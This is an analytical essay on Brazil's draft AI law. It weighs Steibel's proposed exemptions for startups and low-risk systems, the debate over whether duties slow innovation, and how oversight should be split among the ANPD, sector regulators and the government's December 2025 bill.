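Steibel raised the question of who should bear the obligations at a Chamber of Deputies hearing on 6 August 2025. The hearing was about governance, according to *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Nóvoa and Mendonça, 2025). That may be why the exemptions take up a single slide.

Steibel opened with a list of large Brazilian companies that he called "invisible giants", including a bus-parts maker, a pharmacy chain and several farm cooperatives. In the ranking he used, information technology and telecoms account for only about 4 per cent of the revenue of Brazil's thousand largest companies. He presumably meant that an AI law would mostly affect firms that nobody thinks of as AI companies. He then sorted AI into four boxes, by whether it is low-risk or high-risk and whether it is already regulated. He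 put a figure of 90 per cent beside the low-risk boxes without citing a source.

Under the heading of market concentration, he proposed to exempt four kinds of AI in Article 1 of the bill:

- AI that has just left a university
- AI that has just begun in a startup
- AI with limited risks that other rules already cover
- AI that poses a low risk

Article 1 sets the bill's scope, so an exemption there would remove the bans and the rights of affected people as well as the paperwork, unless the drafters added those bans and rights back. The consumer code and the data protection law would still apply, but a startup that sold a social scoring system could escape the bill's ban on such systems.

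The university exemption depends on where a system comes from, and a patient can't tell from that whether it works. "Just left" also needs a time limit, and a large company could benefit from the exemption by funding the research and licensing the result. The bill's existing research exemption is narrower. In the April 2024 draft, it covered testing, development and research on systems not yet on the market. ITS Rio found that distinction arbitrary. It proposed extending the exemption to systems on the market whose purpose remained exclusively scientific, and said that the EU already did this. But the European clause it quotes covers systems put into service solely for scientific research, and doesn't mention the market. Steibel's exemption is broader than ITS Rio's proposal, because AI that has left the university may no longer have a scientific purpose.

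The startup exemption most directly addresses his worry about fixed costs. It is also the easiest to abuse, because a large company can set up a new subsidiary or buy a startup and keep its product exempt. Software from a company with five employees can also rank as many job applicants as software from a company with five thousand. Ending the exemption when a startup is acquired, or when its product reaches a certain number of people, would solve part of this problem.

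Exempting limited risks that other rules cover would spare companies from proving the same thing twice. But it could leave some risks unchecked, depending on what those rules require. A banking rule about solvency, for example, doesn't require a bank to test whether its credit model discriminates.

Exempting low-risk AI still requires someone to decide which systems are low-risk. Bill 2338 requires developers and deployers to document that assessment. If low-risk AI fell outside the law entirely, a company could classify its own product and leave no record for anyone to check. Keeping the documentation duty for these systems and dropping most of the others would give Steibel nearly everything he wants on this point.

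Regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised, time-limited trials under relaxed rules, are another way to help new firms. The April 2024 draft allowed authorities to approve them. ITS Rio wanted to require the authorities to run at least one, pay for it and give small firms and startups priority, much as the EU does. Participants in EU sandboxes remain liable for harm to others. The institute also cited an OECD warning that limited money and time make sandboxes selective, so most startups would not get a place.

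Reducing paperwork for all small firms, while keeping the bans and individual rights intact, would help more of them at less risk. The ANPD set a precedent in Brazil in 2022, when it excused small firms and startups from some data protection duties, such as appointing a data protection officer, unless their data processing was high-risk.

The four exemptions may do little about market concentration. The last two apply to firms of any size, so Google's spam filter would benefit as much as a startup's. ITS Rio's 2024 note cited three dangers identified by the British competition authority: companies that control critical inputs could restrict access to them, incumbents could distort the choice of models, and partnerships between leading firms could entrench their power. Cheaper compliance for startups does little about any of these. The note called for quicker competition enforcement and better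 monitoring of AI markets.

A separate bill comes closer to that. Vilanova (2026) reported in *Votação do PL das big techs deverá ficar para a próxima semana* on 17 November that the bill would widen the powers of Cade, Brazil's competition authority, over large digital platforms and create duties for companies of "systemic relevance". It was still waiting for a vote in early December.

### Whether duties slow innovation

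In a slide for the Chamber, Steibel asks whether obligations slow innovation, and he leaves the question open. Data Privacy Brasil answers no in *Regulation Won't Hold Back AI Innovation in Brazil*. The group argues that the consumer code and the data protection law haven't harmed the market economy, and that health care, aviation and finance are both heavily regulated and highly innovative. It also cites Pix, Brazil's popular instant payment system, which it describes as a product of co-regulation between the Central Bank and financial institutions. Dario Durigan, a finance ministry official, adds that regulation brings predictability and attracts investment.

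The group also asked ChatGPT to play a lobbyist against all AI regulation, and it replied that rules kill innovation and that markets regulate themselves. This shows that the claims are common, but it is little evidence of whether they are true.

The historical examples show that regulation and innovation can coexist, but they are weaker evidence on whether a particular set of duties is worth its cost. Pix is also an odd comparison, because the Central Bank built and runs it, while a startup under Bill 2338 would have to pay for its own compliance. Large firms dominate aviation and banking, and Steibel fears the same outcome for AI.

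The Chamber's hearings don't settle the matter either. Rodrigues and colleagues conclude that clear rules and innovation reinforce each other, but they summarised what speakers told the committee and did not measure costs. Data Privacy Brasil published their study without adopting it as its official position. On the other side, ITS Rio cites a 2024 ruling in which the federal audit court warned that the two main AI bills could endanger innovation and recommended a more flexible approach, like Britain's.

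Steibel and Data Privacy Brasil disagree less than the slogans suggest. Data Privacy Brasil accepts that the bill needs improvement and wants public investment in research, and Steibel told the Senate that regulating AI would help create jobs. Neither the group's reply nor ITS Rio's counts include a measured cost for a small Brazilian firm. The data protection law would be an obvious place to look for one, since it has applied to firms of every size since 2020. Steibel put the law on his slide as a warning about equal duties, while Data Privacy Brasil cites it as proof that broad laws do no harm.

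## Which authority should oversee AI

### The umbrella dilemma

Steibel spoke to the Chamber of Deputies on 6 August 2025, mainly about who should supervise AI. According to a tally by Rodrigues and colleagues, more than half of the speakers at the hearing came from government and none came from universities.

The title "The umbrella dilemma" appears on Steibel's first and last slides, but he doesn't explain it on the slides in between. He probably meant that each authority is an umbrella over part of the economy. A company answers to two supervisors for one system where umbrellas overlap, and to none where there is a gap between them. This reading fits the first two problems on his list, fragmentation between sectors and the residual authority. The third was market concentration, the subject of his four exemptions.

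### Three designs

Steibel compared three ways of organizing AI supervision. For the EU AI Act, he listed four articles. Under these, a European board of member-state representatives coordinates how countries apply the Act. An advisory forum takes input from companies, civil society and researchers, and a panel of independent scientists advises on technical questions. Each country also needs two kinds of authority, one to approve the private bodies that certify some high-risk systems and one to inspect systems on the market and punish violations.

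The slide omits the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It also omits the rule that a country's existing financial supervisor normally inspects the high-risk systems banks use in their financial services. That rule would have helped Steibel's argument.

The Brazilian jurists' draft was simpler because its Article 33 made one competent authority the "central body" for applying the law and writing the rules to implement it.

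In the text before the Chamber, the SIA brings together the ANPD and the sector regulators "without hierarchical subordination". As coordinator, the ANPD must cooperate formally with the sector regulators when it sets the conditions for people to exercise their rights. Under Article 16, which Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) reproduces at length, sector regulators receive the impact assessments and decide which uses in their markets are high-risk. The ANPD issues general guidance on how AI affects rights and publishes the combined list of high-risk uses.

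Bioni and his co-authors had contrasted this arrangement with Europe's, which they described as centralised. Steibel's slide suggests a smaller difference, since national authorities do most of the supervision in Europe, except for general-purpose models.

### The prevailing say

Steibel complains that the bill fragments oversight by splitting decisions about a single system. A company might need a sector regulator to decide whether its system is high-risk. It would then follow the ANPD's criteria for the impact assessment, based on guidelines from Cria, a council within the SIA. If the product also involved a general-purpose model, the ANPD would collaborate with the rest of the SIA to decide which duties on such models to simplify or waive.

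To fix this, he proposes a new paragraph in Article 1 that would let each sector regulator make rules for its sector "in a prevailing manner", according to its legal powers.

Article 16 already contains the same phrase, and Steibel quotes it on one slide. His slide on fragmentation quotes a version of the article with different numbering and without the phrase, so he may have been working from two drafts. The amendment would still change the law, because Article 16 gives sector regulators priority only on the technical and specific aspects of AI in their markets. Article 1 sets the scope of the whole law, so a priority rule there would probably also apply to the articles on individual rights and on how to carry out impact assessments.

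### The residual regulator

For activities with no sector regulator, Article 47 makes the ANPD the residual regulator, with full powers to write rules, inspect and punish. Steibel would add the words "within the scope of its remit".

If the remit includes the powers that Bill 2338 itself grants, the amendment changes almost nothing. If it includes only the ANPD's existing powers over personal data, the amendment leaves a gap in enforcement. For example, software that steers a warehouse robot may use no personal data, so the ANPD could not enforce the AI law against its developer, and no other authority would be responsible for doing so. Steibel presumably meant something like the narrower reading, since the broader one would make the amendment pointless.

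Article 16 applies the same wording to sector regulators, where it works well. The laws on health products, for example, give Anvisa a clearly defined field. A residual regulator is meant to cover whatever other laws leave out, so limiting it to an older remit defeats much of its purpose.

Steibel's slides don't mention another gap in Article 47, which covers only economic activities and so may not apply to policing. Unlike a bank, a police force that uses facial recognition has no sector regulator.

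### A bank, a hospital and an employer

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan. The Senate's text leaves credit scoring off the high-risk list, as Barbieri Advogados notes, so under Article 16 the Central Bank would first decide whether the model is high-risk. If it decided so, it would receive the bank's impact assessment and supervise the safeguards, while the ANPD would set the general procedure for the assessment. The ANPD could also order its own audit of the model. Separately, it would enforce the data protection law against the bank, because the model uses customers' personal data.

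A customer who is refused a loan could therefore complain to two authorities, and the bank might have to send both of them the same documents. Under Steibel's amendment, the Central Bank's rules on AI would prevail. This would reduce the overlap, but some would remain because the ANPD's data protection powers come from a different law.

Anvisa would examine a hospital's diagnostic tool as a health product, as it did with the breast cancer system Linda. The amendment would help the developer, since Anvisa's technical requirements would probably override any conflicting ones from the ANPD. But a private health insurer might refuse to pay for treatment because of the tool's result, and insurers answer to ANS, the agency for private health plans. The amendment puts sector regulators ahead of the ANPD, but it doesn't settle a dispute between Anvisa and ANS, which are both sector regulators. They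 would still need an agreement, which the bill already lets the ANPD negotiate within the SIA.

The hiring tool is the simplest case under the current bill. Recruitment has no sector regulator, so the ANPD would have full powers over the developer, distributor and employer.

Steibel's amendment makes this case harder to oversee. Job applications contain personal data, so even on the narrow reading the ANPD could investigate how the employer used them and whether the software discriminated. But if the developer sold a finished program that the employer runs on its own computers, it may never have handled the applicants' data. The ANPD might then be unable to demand the developer's test records, which could be the best evidence of whether the program works. The applicant would lose protection, and the amendment would not give any sector regulator a role in the case.

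General-purpose models raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, because they do not belong to any one sector. The EU made one office responsible for supervising these models. Under Steibel's amendments, each sector regulator would control the uses in its field, but it is unclear who would supervise the model itself.

### The case for a stronger centre

In May 2024, while the Senate was revising the bill, the ANPD endorsed a hybrid system in *PL 2338* (2024). Agencies such as the Central Bank and Anatel, the telecoms regulator, would keep their powers under a central coordinator. The ANPD argued that someone has to harmonise the rules because AI crosses sector boundaries. It proposed itself as coordinator because data protection also spans public and private life, and because it already had relevant technical expertise.

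The ANPD had an interest in recommending itself for a larger role, but its argument about the state is harder to dismiss. The coordinator would also have to regulate public bodies, so the ANPD wanted the law to guarantee its independence, with fixed terms for its directors and no ministry above it. Steibel's amendments don't deal with this problem, since giving sector regulators priority does little for someone whom a police camera has misidentified.

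Data Privacy Brasil wrote to the Chamber's committee in September 2025, a month after Steibel spoke. It also thought that the bill mixed up the authorities' powers, and it predicted conflicting rules and legal uncertainty. Its solution was close to the opposite of his. Data Privacy Brasil proposed that:

- sector regulators could make specific rules only within parameters that the ANPD had already set
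- the ANPD could review a sector regulator's decision to classify a system as high-risk
- the ANPD would have priority in opening investigations, and could invite sector regulators to join
- the ANPD would have the last word within the administration on what the law means

The main advantage of common minimum rules is that people would have the same rights whichever authority oversees the lender. A department store that sells on its own instalment plan may score customers in much the same way as a bank does, but it would probably fall under the ANPD instead of the Central Bank. If the Central Bank accepted a one-line explanation for refusing credit and the ANPD required the main factors in the decision, two people with the same finances would have different rights. Steibel's amendment would make this difference more likely, because the Central Bank could depart from the ANPD's rules on rights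 as well as on technical matters.

Data Privacy Brasil's version has problems of its own. In Article 16, it keeps the wording that gives sector regulators the prevailing say but adds a power for the ANPD to review their classifications, which would leave plenty of room for legal disputes. The priority it gives the ANPD in investigations also seems excessive. The ANPD could open a case about a bank's credit model without involving the Central Bank, which knows far more about credit.

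Regulatory capture is another reason to want a strong central authority. An agency that deals with the same few companies for years can come to share their view of what is reasonable, especially if its staff later work for them. Credit scoring is an obvious area of concern. Barbieri Advogados expects the Chamber's decision on whether to list it as high-risk to depend on the balance between lobbying by the financial sector and pressure from consumer advocates. If the Chamber leaves it off the list, the decision passes to the Central Bank, and Steibel's amendment would make that decision harder for anyone outside the bank to correct.

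Centralisation doesn't remove the risk, because large AI companies would have strong reason to try to influence the authority that mattered most to them. A second authority with the power to review classifications is a better safeguard than a single authority of either kind. Data Privacy Brasil's proposal includes such a review, unlike Steibel's.

Steibel's amendment is most useful for avoiding duplicated technical requirements. A medical software company shouldn't have to meet two authorities' different tests of accuracy, and Anvisa is better placed to judge accuracy. But Article 16 already provides most of this benefit. Limiting the amendment to technical requirements, while applying the ANPD's minimum rules on rights in every sector, would keep the benefit with fewer drawbacks.

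### The government's bill of December 2025

The Senate's text also had a constitutional weakness. The Senate gave the ANPD new powers on its own initiative, but only the president may propose such changes to federal bodies. Barbieri Advogados calls this a *vício de iniciativa*, a defect in who started the bill. Under the Supreme Court's case law, the president's signature doesn't cure this defect. A company fined by the ANPD could therefore challenge the authority's power to fine it, even if nobody disputed the duty it had broken.

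President Lula's government responded with Bill 6237/2025, which reached the Chamber on 8 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation, and Governance*. The bill again sets up the SIA but divides power differently. In *Indicação nº 121/2025*, Marques Junior (2025) referred the bill to the AI commission of the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers and noted that it changes Bill 2338's provisions.

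A new Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence, made up of the heads of the ANPD and up to five ministries, would be at the top of the oversight system. It would approve strategic guidelines for the ANPD and the sector regulators to implement, and could require them to consider updating the high-risk uses. Two committees would give advice, one with members from civil society and industry and the other with independent scientists. The first has the same initials as Cria but would only advise, whereas the Senate's text required the ANPD to build on Cria's guidelines.

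Sector regulators would write specific rules for AI in their fields, inspect companies and punish violations. They would also define new high-risk uses and decide when to relax duties. These powers are close to what Steibel wanted. But the regulators' rules would have to respect the ANPD's binding general norms, and no clause in the bill gives them the final say. The ANPD would have to consult them before issuing those norms but would not have to follow their advice.

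The government also rejected his limit on the residual regulator. Its version of the clause restores the ANPD's full powers and extends them from economic activities to "economic and social" ones. That could close part of the gap for public services, although it is still uncertain whether policing counts as a social activity.

The Central Bank would therefore decide whether the bank's credit scoring is high-risk, and the ANPD would set the format of the impact assessment. Anvisa would have the same role for the diagnostic tool. A decree would determine which sector authorities belong to the SIA, so the ANPD would oversee the hiring tool unless the government names another authority for it. Deputies could still add Steibel's clauses, because they can amend a bill of this kind if they keep to its subject and don't add spending.

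The new council is also a problem for the ANPD, which asked in 2024 for independence from ministers. The ANPD would have one of at most six seats on the council, which would set the ANPD's strategic guidelines. Ministers can settle disputes between agencies, which the Senate's text left largely to cooperation. They can also be lenient toward AI that their own ministries use.

### The ANPD's position through 2026

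Marques Junior notes that the ANPD had changed from an authority into a regulatory agency by the time the government sent its bill. It is now called the National Data Protection Agency and keeps the same initials. The change brings it closer to the independent regulator it had described in 2024. A September 2025 law on protecting children online also gives it duties beyond data protection, so Steibel's phrase "within the scope of its remit" would now cover somewhat more than when he proposed it.

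The ANPD began work in 2020 and issued its first significant sanction in 2023. Barbieri Advogados credits it with acting against Meta and the iris-scanning company World, but describes its technical staff as limited. Judging by how the data protection law was enforced, the firm thinks meaningful enforcement of an AI law might not begin until 2030 or later, even if Congress had passed it in 2026. The limited staff and possible delay are practical reasons to rely on existing supervisors where they exist, as Steibel proposes. Hiring software has no such supervisor, so someone would have to build the expertise from the start.

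Congress has passed neither bill, so the ANPD does not yet coordinate AI oversight. It can act on AI where personal data or its duties towards children are involved, and sector regulators can use their existing powers. The Superior Electoral Court imposed its own demands on companies for the 2026 elections, and Startupi described those demands as immediate and severe.
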